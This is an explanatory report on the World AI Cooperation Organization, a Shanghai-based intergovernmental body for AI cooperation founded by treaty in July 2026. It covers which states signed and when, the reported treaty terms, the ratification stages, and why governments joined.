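# Which states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, and which stayed out

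## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization, and how was it founded?

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organisation for cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI), based in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and on 16 July 2026 China and 28 other states signed its founding treaty, the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. More states joined over the following months. By 9 November China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua. China's legislature had voted three days earlier to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), but the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described WAICO as still in preparation.

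Most of the founding members belong to the Global South, loosely the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a bulletin from the European standards bodies' office in China, lists 37 members, none of them from the European Union (EU) or the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Several WAICO members already belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that Brazil, Russia, India and China started and have since enlarged. Several also belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian political and security body whose members include China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran, Belarus and Central Asian states.

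### What makes it an organisation

An intergovernmental organisation is a body that states create by treaty and that then exists separately from them. It normally has organs that meet regularly, a staff, a budget, and the legal capacity to own property and sign contracts in its own name. One example is the African Regional Intellectual Property Organization, a much smaller body that deals with patents and trademarks. Its treaty, in the text that ICT Policy Africa hosts, establishes the organisation and gives it a Council of Ministers, an Administrative Council and a Secretariat. The treaty also gives it a general fund and the power to buy and sell property, and requires its director general to agree with the host government on the organisation's privileges and immunities.

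WAICO follows this pattern on paper, with a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. WAICO's leadership was not yet settled when SESEC wrote, after 37 states had joined.

Much of what governments did about AI in the summer of 2026 took lighter forms, such as summit declarations, which record what leaders agreed but create no permanent staff to follow up. G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian, France, in June, including a call for a safer digital space for minors, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A subject can also drop out between meetings. The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme with a reporting framework for AI developers, received an update in May on the margins of a digital ministers' meeting, but the leaders' texts a month later did not mention it.

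The legal form of a body is a poor guide to its resources. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, is based on a nonbinding declaration, yet in July the US State Department invited bids for projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each.

A forum is looser still, since participants take on no obligations to one another by attending. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the Shanghai signing. All 193 UN member states had a place there, alongside companies, academics and civil society groups, a far wider attendance than WAICO has. But Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants pointed out that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A treaty organisation has no such end date unless its members write one in, and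 its secretariat can keep working between meetings and after changes of government.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presented WAICO as the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Governments were already cooperating through the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which works under the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart to that partnership, oriented towards developing countries. If WAICO is the first, it is so only in its legal form, as a free-standing AI organisation with its own treaty.

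### From the 2023 initiative to the Shanghai signing

The official history of WAICO starts with the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that Chinese president Xi Jinping put forward in 2023. China later submitted the text to a UN commission on science and technology (China, 2025). The initiative describes AI as a source of great opportunities and hard-to-predict risks. It calls on states to give development and security equal weight and to build open, fair and effective governance through dialogue. SESEC identifies two of its principles as the groundwork for WAICO: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN. The initiative had no members or office, and other governments could endorse or ignore it.

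China then added to it piece by piece. In *Full text*, the published version of his Shanghai speech, Xi (2026) listed a UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building, a Chinese action plan on the same subject, and an initiative for international cooperation on applying AI across the economy. The resolution has the broadest backing of the three, because the Assembly adopted it by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres credited China with helping to bring it about.

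Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented the proposal as part of a Chinese effort to make AI development and governance more open, inclusive and equitable. A Global AI Governance Action Plan came out the same day. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), China was already leaning towards Shanghai as the headquarters. Ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries attended the conference, according to the same source, but attending did not commit their countries to joining.

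Xi presented the plan on 1 November 2025 at the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, South Korea. He hoped the organisation would provide the world with public goods in AI through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. Fudan University describes this as the first time China's top leader had formally proposed the idea at a multilateral summit. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' meeting, and they see the speech as positioning China as a champion of multilateral cooperation on AI.

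The next public step came on 17 June 2026, at a Beijing press conference for a government white paper on global governance. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said there that China was speeding up its preparations and that all parties were welcome to join (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the state planning agency, added that China supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, still called the Shanghai headquarters tentative. No government formally announced that it would join before the day of the signing, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Any negotiations over the text seem to have taken place largely out of public view.

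Wang signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026, on the eve of that year's World AI Conference. Ministers and other representatives of states including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia signed alongside him. Guterres and representatives of other countries and international organisations attended, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

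Xi announced the new body the next day, in his opening speech to the conference. Vaid (2026) reported in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* that it was the first time he had attended in person. He described WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South and a milestone in the history of AI. The presidents and prime ministers who spoke after him, from Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand, welcomed the signing, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

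Journalists disagreed about the tone of the speech. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) stressed the appeal for a common effort, while Vaid presented the speech as a challenge to US dominance. The speech supports both readings. Xi asked for a "symphony of international cooperation", but he also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, language that Chinese officials often direct at American limits on technology exports.

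Xi also said that WAICO "has come into being". Three days later, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian spoke more carefully, and more accurately, of "major progress in establishing" it, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On 17 July 2026 there was a text with 29 signatures, but the organisation had not yet begun its work.

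### Aims and priorities

Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. A summary published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the day of the signing says WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep its development "beneficial, safe and fair". SESEC also lists respect for national sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations, and the goal of closing the gap between countries with and without AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body to which Russia and several of its neighbours belong, lists some more technical functions. They include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems from different suppliers work together, and supporting open-source development, in which developers publish their software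 for others to use and adapt.

Few governments would object to such broad aims. The three priorities that Chinese officials described to Xinhua after the signing are more specific. 孙 and 周 (2026) set them out in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*.

Capacity building comes first. The term covers training, equipment, advice and shared technology that help a country use and govern AI on its own. The officials named as the means policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research. There is evidence that governments want this. Tanner and colleagues report that, in the more than 1,500 submissions to the written consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most other groups put safety first.

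The second priority is to match countries that need an AI system with those that can provide one. WAICO would also encourage joint scientific, industrial and open-source projects. The officials tied this work to "AI Plus", China's programme for spreading AI through the economy, with allowance for each country's conditions. Most of the members have limited technological capabilities, according to SESEC, so China would probably be the main supplier, at least at first.

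The three priorities include neither safety nor technical standards, although Xi's speech called for AI to remain under human control and for closer alignment of governance rules and standards. The projects may still spread standards, since a country that builds its public services on another country's systems tends to adopt the technical choices built into them. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice. Officials told Xinhua that joining would not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or unnecessarily restrict its own AI development.

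The third priority is to support the UN. This includes carrying out the Global Digital Compact, a text on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024, and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty and improving health, education and the environment. How this would work is less clear. When a reporter asked on 17 July how WAICO related to the UN's own platform for AI governance, Lin Jian replied that China was committed to governing AI under the UN framework. He did not describe any division of work between WAICO and the UN platform (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

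Others put more weight on the organisation's separation from the UN. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), China Economic Review's summary of reporting by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes an effort to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Tanner and colleagues see an ambition to build an alternative institutional structure. The two accounts are legally compatible, because an organisation can endorse the UN Charter in its treaty and still answer only to its own members.

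In Shanghai, Guterres was friendly to WAICO but did not give it the central role. His speech (Guterres, 2026, *Secretary-General*) called it the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He also said that every nation needed a seat at the table, and that the table already existed in the form of the UN's Global Dialogue. Xinhua quoted the remark about the seat but omitted the one about the Dialogue. Guterres also asked his audience to support two UN projects in the field that WAICO prioritises. One is a network of centres for AI capacity building, for which more than 20 countries, including China, had already nominated institutions. The other is a Global Fund for AI, on which he promised recommendations soon.

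## Which states signed, and when?

Twenty-nine states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Dominica followed on 30 July and seven more states on 31 July, which brought the total to 37. The Foreign Ministry later counted 38 states without naming them, and it is unclear which state was the 38th.

The ministry's notice of the July ceremony also gave a total without a full list, and named the signing officials of only six countries. The names of the other countries come mainly from the annex to SESEC's bulletin of 7 August, which covers 37 states and marks the eight that signed after the ceremony.

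### The 29 states that signed on 16 July

| Region | States | Known signing officials |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (12) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | China: Wang Yi, foreign minister. Indonesia: Airlangga Hartarto, coordinating minister for economic affairs. Kazakhstan: Zhaslan Madiyev, deputy prime minister and minister of AI and digital development. Laos: Thongsavanh Phomvihane, deputy prime minister and foreign minister. Oman: Ali Amer Al Shidhani, undersecretary for communications and information technology. Pakistan: Mohammad Ishaq Dar, deputy prime minister and foreign minister |
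| Africa (10) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | – |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (4) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | – |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Russia: Maxim Oreshkin, deputy chief of staff of the Presidential Executive Office |

Congo (Brazzaville) is the Republic of the Congo, not its much larger neighbour, the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

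Six of the seven officials appear in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The seventh, Oman's, appears in Ameerudheen's *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body* (2026). None was a president or prime minister. Laos and Pakistan sent their foreign ministers, Kazakhstan its minister for AI, Indonesia a senior economic minister, and Oman an official from its transport and communications ministry. A signer's rank does not change the signature's legal effect, as long as the government authorised them to sign.

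Accounts differ on who signed for Russia. The Chinese ministry and ANTARA, Indonesia's national news agency, both name Oreshkin. But the Serbian site Nova srpska politička misao (2026) reported in *Шангај* that Russia's digital minister had signed. The Chinese account deserves more weight because China hosted the ceremony and its ministry gave the signer's name and office.

Ameerudheen dates Oman's signature to Friday, which was 17 July, a day after the ceremony. This is probably a mistake, since the same article counts Oman among the 29 and reports that Al Shidhani led its delegation at the signing ceremony.

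Indonesian President Prabowo Subianto gave the order to sign at a cabinet meeting on 13 July, three days before the ceremony, according to ANTARA. Late decisions like this may be one reason governments did not announce their membership in advance.

### How far other evidence supports the list

*Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) listed 28 states on 20 July, well before SESEC's list appeared, and all 28 are among SESEC's 29. It leaves out only Pakistan. This was almost certainly an oversight, since the article gives the total as 29 and China's ministry had named Pakistan's foreign minister as a signer.

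There is evidence beyond these two lists for 20 of the 29 states. The Chinese ministry's notice covers China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. RCC, the regional communications body, counts six of its members among the 29, namely Kazakhstan, Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Oman's undersecretary explained to the press why his country had joined.

South Africa's government news agency called the country a founding member in a report that allAfrica republished, *South Africa, China Deepen AI and Science Partnership At Global Summit* (2026). Science minister Blade Nzimande, who was in Shanghai for the conference, thanked China for inviting South Africa to WAICO's launch and promised to help get the organisation running. The agency did not report whether Nzimande or someone else had signed.

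*Vice Foreign Minister Miao Deyu Meets with Kenyan Principal Secretary* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that on 3 August Miao congratulated Kenya on becoming a founding member, and that Abraham Korir SingOei, principal secretary in Kenya's foreign ministry, replied that Kenya was honoured to be one. The wording is China's, but the Chinese ministry would have had little reason to attribute such a remark to a visiting official if Kenya had not signed.

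The evidence for Lesotho also comes from China. Lesotho Tribune's *Lesotho joins WAICO as founding member* (2026) reported that the Chinese embassy in Maseru had congratulated the country on joining. Lesotho's government had not yet said what it would do next.

Brazil's membership is better documented. Forum Macao, a body for cooperation between China and Portuguese-speaking countries, names it as a founding member in *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). ANTARA also reports that Brazilian and South African representatives signed. A Reuters story on the website AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), names Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela as signatories, and China Economic Review, summarising Caixin, adds Ethiopia and Cameroon.

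The evidence is thinner for the remaining nine states: Algeria, Cambodia, Congo, Malaysia, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Senegal and Zambia. It consists mainly of the lists by Starr and SESEC. Cambodia's inclusion has some indirect support, because its leader welcomed the signing from the conference stage the next day. The lack of evidence is most surprising for Malaysia, given the size of its technology industry. Starr counts it among the Southeast Asian signatories but does not name the official who signed. Both lists include all nine states, so a mistake is unlikely, though the lists may draw on a common source.

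### Why some early counts fell short of 29

The Reuters story gave the correct total, but its breakdown is one country short. It named six signatories (Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela) and added 10 African and 12 Asian countries, which makes 28. The African and Asian figures match SESEC's list if China is counted as Asian and Russia is not. The missing country must therefore be Nicaragua, the only country in Europe or the Americas on that list that Reuters did not name.

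Serbian outlets reported lower totals. Sputnik Србија's *Русија, Кина, Србија и још 25 држава основале Светску организацију за сарадњу* (2026), published on the afternoon of the signing, listed Russia, China, Serbia and 25 other states, or 28 in all. Nova srpska politička misao opened its report with the same figures, but its headline had Russia, China and 25 others "including Serbia", which makes 27. The figure of 27 looks like an editing error. The figure of 28 may have been an early count, since the Chinese ministry and reports from Indonesia, Oman and Lesotho all give 29.

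Regional totals also vary because sources classify Russia and Georgia differently. SESEC puts Russia in Asia and puts Georgia, one of the later signatories, in Europe. The UN's statistical office puts Russia in Eastern Europe and Georgia in Western Asia. For the 37 states, the two methods happen to give the same totals: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. If both Russia and Georgia are counted in Europe, the totals become 15 for Asia and four for Europe. Regional figures can therefore differ between reports even if no state has joined or left.

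### The eight signatures of late July

The dates and signers of the next eight signatures come from *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| State | Date | Signing official |
|---|---|---|
| Dominica | 30 July | Martin Charles, ambassador to China |
| Brunei | 31 July | Mohammed Riza, minister of transport and infocommunications |
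| Georgia | 31 July | Paata Kalandadze, ambassador to China |
| Iran | 31 July | Abdolreza Rahmani Fazli, ambassador to China |
| Sudan | 31 July | Omer Eisa Ahmed, ambassador to China |
| Tanzania | 31 July | Suleiman Haji Suleiman, ambassador to China |
| Togo | 31 July | Cina Lawson, minister of public service efficiency and digital transformation |
| Vietnam | 31 July | Hoang Van Tuan, chargé d'affaires at the embassy in China |

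Dominica is the small Caribbean island state, not the Dominican Republic. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed in the presence of Liu Bin, a Chinese assistant foreign minister. Georgia and Tanzania signed separately on the same day.

These signings were more modest than the July ceremony, which the UN secretary-general had attended. Only Brunei and Togo sent ministers. The other six governments used diplomats already posted to China, and Vietnam's signer was a chargé d'affaires, who runs an embassy when there is no ambassador. Little can be inferred from this, because having an ambassador already in the country sign is the easiest way to sign a treaty, and some of these governments may have finished their internal procedures too late for 16 July. All eight signed within 15 days of the ceremony, which suggests that at least some of them had already been considering it.

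SESEC describes the eight as "acceding" to the agreement, a term lawyers usually use for a state that joins a treaty without having signed it first. The Chinese ministry, however, states that all eight signed. It also treats them as founding members, since its later count of 38 doesn't distinguish the states that attended the ceremony from those that came afterwards. This matches ANTARA's summary of the agreement, under which all signatory countries become founding members.

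### The 38th founding member

SESEC's 37 names are one short of the count that Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, gave in November, as 曹 and 孙 reported.

The simplest explanation is that another state signed between early August and early November, with little publicity. The figures could also mean that 30 states signed in July, which with the eight later signatures would make exactly 38. China's notice of the July ceremony can be read this way, because it mentions Wang's signature first and then refers to representatives of 29 countries, starting with Kazakhstan's. But this reading requires a thirtieth state that both Starr and SESEC missed, and Forum Macao and the lists all include China in the 29. A late signature is more likely, though without a name or a date it is only an inference.

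Thirty-seven states signed from 16 to 31 July, but the official count rose by at most one over the next three months.

### Who is not on the list

Brunei and Vietnam raised the number of Southeast Asian members from the five Starr counted in July to seven, a majority of the 11 countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Timor-Leste are not among the 37. Thailand's absence is odd because its leader had praised the signing in Shanghai. Of the five Central Asian states, all but Turkmenistan signed.

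Membership is patchier elsewhere. The 13 African members make up about a quarter of the continent's states and do not include Nigeria or Egypt, two of its three most populous countries. In Latin America, Brazil signed but Mexico and Argentina did not. Oman is the only Gulf Arab monarchy that signed, and no Pacific island state did. India did not sign either, as Starr pointed out, and is the largest developing country outside the organisation.

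None of the 37 named states belongs to the G7 or the EU. The European states among them are Belarus, Russia, Serbia and, by SESEC's classification, Georgia. Serbia and Georgia have applied to join the EU. The unnamed 38th state is very unlikely to be a G7 or EU member. A first signature from either group would have been a considerable diplomatic success for China, so Guo would have had good reason to mention it when he announced the total.

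## What does signing the agreement commit a state to?

Signing commits a state to very little. The state declares its support for the text, and China counts the state as a founding member, but under the usual rules of treaty law the state does not yet owe WAICO money or have to follow its decisions. Those duties begin only after the state ratifies the agreement and the agreement enters into force. By early December 2026, China was the only founding member publicly reported to have ratified, and no one had announced that the agreement was in force.

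### The terms of the agreement

According to 孙 and 周, the agreement covers WAICO's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making procedures and membership. SESEC summarises some of these provisions, citing a copy of the text on the digital policy website Digital Watch. The table combines the two accounts. Neither account gives the voting rule, members' financial contributions, the withdrawal terms or how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force.

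| Subject | Reported terms | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Any state can join | Whether existing members must approve a newcomer |
| Founding members | States that signed on 16 July have this status | Any deadline, and any privileges attached to the status |
| Council | Takes decisions; can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups | Whether every member has a seat |
| Voting | The agreement contains rules on decision-making | The majority required; any veto or extra votes |
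| Secretariat | Carries out the Council's decisions | How its head gets the job |
| Observers | The Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations | What observers may do |
| Money | – | Whether members pay dues, and China's share of the budget |
| Withdrawal | – | Whether a member can leave, and with how much notice |
| Entry into force | – | The number of ratifications needed |

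The voting rule matters most to the smaller members, because it determines whether they could outvote China. 孙 and 周 report that members will follow the principles of sovereign equality, mutual respect and consultation. Sovereign equality suggests one vote per state, but doesn't guarantee it. The UN Charter states the same principle but gives five countries a veto in the Security Council. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank that China launched in 2015, votes depend mainly on shareholdings. China holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the bank's most important decisions.

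It is also unclear how far the Council could bind its members. Chinese officials promised no unnecessary restrictions on members' AI development, which does not rule out restrictions that members consider necessary. Harmonising technical standards, which is on RCC's list of functions, could mean anything from publishing recommendations to adopting rules that members must apply at home. Most international organisations can only make recommendations unless their treaty clearly gives them more power, and no account of the agreement mentions such a power.

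A government unwilling to join could still follow the Council's work as an observer, if the Council agreed to admit it. But SESEC mentions only states and intergovernmental organisations as possible observers. Companies, which build most advanced AI systems, would probably have to take part through working groups or as members of national delegations.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out most of the rules on treaties, a state can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. The state must then give at least 12 months' notice. Founding treaties of international organisations usually have an exit clause, so these rules may never matter for WAICO.

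### Was there a deadline at the end of July?

Eight states signed on the last two days of July, which suggests a deadline. Founding treaties sometimes reserve founder status for states that act by a certain date. China previously gave countries until 31 March 2015 to apply for founding membership of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and Russia, Brazil and Australia announced their applications in the last few days of March.

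The best evidence that WAICO had a signing deadline is that signatures almost stopped afterwards. If governments could have kept signing on the same terms, signatures would probably have continued at a slower rate.

A cut-off on 31 July is possible but unconfirmed, and there are also reasons to doubt it. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported the signings in detail but mentioned no time limit. Five of the eight states signed at a single meeting with Liu Bin, so the Foreign Ministry's calendar alone explains much of the clustering. If the unidentified 38th founding member signed after July, the deadline was later or did not exist.

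Joining late probably makes little difference to a state's obligations, since countries that join an organisation late normally take on the same duties as the founders. They may lose prestige, and perhaps a say in early decisions such as the choice of the first head of the Secretariat.

### From signature to membership

Signing is usually the first stage in becoming bound by a treaty. It shows that a government accepts the text and intends to consider joining, and it creates one modest legal duty. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. Few government actions seem likely to breach this duty towards WAICO. Using American chips, joining a rival initiative or failing to send anyone to Shanghai would not breach it.

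A signatory can also later decide not to join. Russia signed the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, in 2000, and announced in 2016 that it would not become a party. It had never ratified the treaty, so it had never been a member.

Unlike some treaties, the WAICO agreement does not seem to bind a state by signature alone, at least not China, whose legislature had to approve it after the foreign minister signed. 曹 and 孙 quote the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that China had "taken the lead" in ratifying, which implies that he expected others to follow.

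To ratify a treaty, a government first obtains whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament. It then sends a formal document, the instrument of ratification, to the treaty's depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the official records. The state gives its consent to other countries through this second step, so a parliament can approve a treaty months before the country counts as having ratified it.

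Now that Brazil has signed, for example, the next step is for its president to send the text to Congress, which under the constitution has the final say over treaties that place burdens on the nation's assets. Compulsory membership dues would clearly be such a burden, and in any case Brazilian governments send Congress most treaties that create lasting obligations. The Chamber of Deputies votes first, then the Senate. If both approve, Congress issues a legislative decree, which allows the president to ratify but doesn't oblige them to.

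The president would then ratify the agreement, and Brazil would deposit its instrument of ratification. If enough other states had already deposited theirs, Brazil would become a full member, usually after a short waiting period. Otherwise, it would have to wait until they had. A final presidential decree would publish the agreement and give it effect in Brazilian law.

Ratification can take less than a year or several decades. Brazil signed the agreement on the BRICS countries' New Development Bank in July 2014, and by July 2015 all five founders had ratified it and it was in force. But Brazil signed the Vienna Convention in 1969 and did not ratify it until 2009. The convention lacked the bank's strong political backing and launch date. The timing is not ideal for WAICO, because Brazil held a general election in October 2026 and the new Congress takes its seats in February 2027.

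South Africa and Kenya also require parliamentary approval for most treaties of this kind. In one-party states such as Laos, Cuba and Vietnam, the legislature rarely blocks a treaty once the leadership has decided to join, so the speed of ratification depends more on how much priority the government gives it.

The last stage is entry into force, which normally requires a fixed number of ratifications. The agreement then binds only the states that have ratified it, so WAICO could legally come into existence with far fewer than 38 members. China might still count the remaining signatories as founding members, but they would have no automatic right to vote in the Council and no duty to pay for it.

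### China's ratification

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which handles most legislative business between the annual sessions of China's parliament, approved the agreement on 6 November 2026. Its one-sentence decision attaches no reservation (a statement that excludes or changes the effect of part of a treaty).

Neither Xinhua's report on the session nor Guo's remarks three days later mentions the deposit of China's instrument. The deposit is probably a formality. Under Chinese law, the president and the foreign minister still have to sign the instrument, but there is no realistic chance they would refuse. If China is also the depositary, as host governments often are, it would deposit the instrument with its own foreign ministry.

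The vote came 16 weeks after China signed. That is quick by international standards, but it doesn't suggest great urgency, because China had proposed WAICO and faced no domestic opposition to it. No second ratification had appeared in English- or Chinese-language coverage by early December, though a parliamentary vote in Kyrgyzstan or Togo might be reported only in the local press.

### Why Xi could announce WAICO before it existed

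The legal stages explain how Xi could announce in July that WAICO had come into being while Guo still spoke of preparations in November.

Xi was celebrating a political event. Twenty-nine governments had just agreed on a text, a name and a headquarters. The phrase he used, *yingyun ersheng*, is a Chinese idiom for something that emerges because the times call for it, and it has no precise legal meaning.

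Other official statements were more careful from the start. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) already called the signatories founding members, but said that WAICO "will be" an independent organisation. On the day of Xi's speech, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian quoted the president's words and then, according to Xinhua, promised that China would work with the founding members to get the organisation running as soon as possible. Two days later, 孙 and 周 reported that the agreement had laid a legal foundation for WAICO's "formal establishment", which was therefore still to come. RCC's notice of 17 July, however, described WAICO as established, with 29 "member states".

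Much remained to be done in November. According to 曹 and 孙, Guo said that month that China would push for WAICO to start operating as an actual entity. He gave no date for this, and didn't mention a first Council meeting or a candidate to lead the Secretariat.

An organisation can do useful work before its treaty enters into force. Sixty-one states signed the constitution of the World Health Organization in July 1946, but it took until April 1948 for the required 26 UN members to ratify it. In the meantime, an interim commission did some of the organisation's work, including helping Egypt fight a cholera epidemic in 1947. WAICO's founding members could set up something similar, or China could run training courses in WAICO's name at its own expense. But the interim commission rested on a separate arrangement that the signatories made at the same conference, and there is no report of a similar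 arrangement for WAICO.

### The mangrove and mediation precedents

China has recently founded two other treaty organisations on its own territory, and both give some idea of what to expect. The International Mangrove Center in Shenzhen promotes mangrove conservation, and the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong mediates international disputes.

| Organisation | First signatures | Signatories | Ratifications needed | Progress |
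|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Mangrove Center | November 2024 | 21 by June 2026 | 5 | 8 instruments deposited by June 2026 |
| International Organization for Mediation | 30 May 2025 | 33 on the first day | 3 | In force on 29 August 2025; opened in October 2025 |
| WAICO | 16 July 2026 | 29 on the first day, 38 by November 2026 | Not reported | China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026 |

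The mediation body shows how quickly such an agreement can take effect. China's legislature approved the convention within a month of the signing, and it was in force two months later. This was possible because China needed only two partners out of more than 30 to bring it into force. Several states that later signed the WAICO agreement, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Belarus and Cuba, had also signed the mediation convention on the first day.

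WAICO is already behind that schedule. The mediation convention was in force within three months of opening for signature, but three months after the WAICO agreement opened, China's own legislature had not yet approved it. The threshold for entry into force may be higher this time, which would make early ratification by China less useful, or China may have wanted to settle the leadership and budget first.

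The mangrove centre is a better guide to how many signatories eventually ratify. About a year and a half after the first signatures, eight of its 21 signatories (38 per cent) had deposited their instruments. At the same pace, 14 or 15 of WAICO's 38 founding members would have ratified by early 2028. This is a rough estimate from a single case. The actual number could be higher, because AI is a higher priority for most governments than mangroves, and China has invested much more prestige in WAICO and will probably press harder for ratifications. But an AI treaty could also attract more scrutiny in parliaments such as Brazil's, especially if it turns out to require large contributions or if the United States objects.

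When WAICO legally comes into existence depends mostly on how many ratifications the agreement requires, which the published accounts omit. If the threshold is three or five, as in the two earlier treaties, the agreement could well enter into force in the first half of 2027, with China and a few governments that can ratify quickly. A threshold of 15 would delay it to about 2028 if ratifications came at the same pace as for the mangrove centre. In either case, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya could still be outside the organization when the Council first meets, and China and the states that ratify fastest would make the early decisions.

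## Why did these states sign?

Governments that explained their decision mostly hoped for help building up AI at home and a say in international rules that others might otherwise write without them. Russia also wanted foreign customers for its own AI. Good relations with China mattered too, though officials tended to speak of investment and partnership instead. Signing committed states to so little that none of these motives had to be very strong.

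### What China offered

In Shanghai on 17 July, Xi promised that over the next five years China would give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training, work with six regional groups to set up centres for applying AI, and let 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system. Xi described the 5,000 places as "opportunities in AI training and seminar programs". Fortune (2026) and Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) also reported them as training opportunities, though some other reports described them as research projects.

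The number is small, at 1,000 places a year, or about eight for each of the world's roughly 130 developing countries. Even if China reserved every place for the other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year. Pakistan alone aims to train a million people in AI by 2030, under a policy its cabinet approved in 2025. China's aid seminars often last only a few weeks, so they suit officials better than engineers. They could still make a difference in a country like Lesotho, where few civil servants work on digital policy.

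The regional centres would reach well beyond WAICO's known signatories. China plans to develop them with BRICS, the SCO, ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League and CELAC, a bloc of Latin American and Caribbean countries. Together, these groups include Thailand, Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico and India, none of which is among the 37 known signatories. Xi did not make WAICO membership a condition for any of his three promises, so a government could stay out and still send its officials on the courses.

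Open models, which anyone can download, run and adapt, are also available to both members and non-members. Xi urged countries to encourage open source, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its powerful Kimi K3 model around the time of the conference. A government can run an open model on its own computers and keep its data in the country, but it still needs enough specialised computing power and people who can maintain the system.

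It is unclear how long Chinese companies will keep releasing their best models this way. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, discussed this in *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments that Stanford University's DigiChina project published after the conference. She pointed out that larger models cost more to train, which makes it more tempting to charge for them, and that powerful models are riskier to release. She still concluded from Xi's speech that China wasn't ready to give up open source. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, mentioned media reports of possible restrictions on access to Chinese open models.

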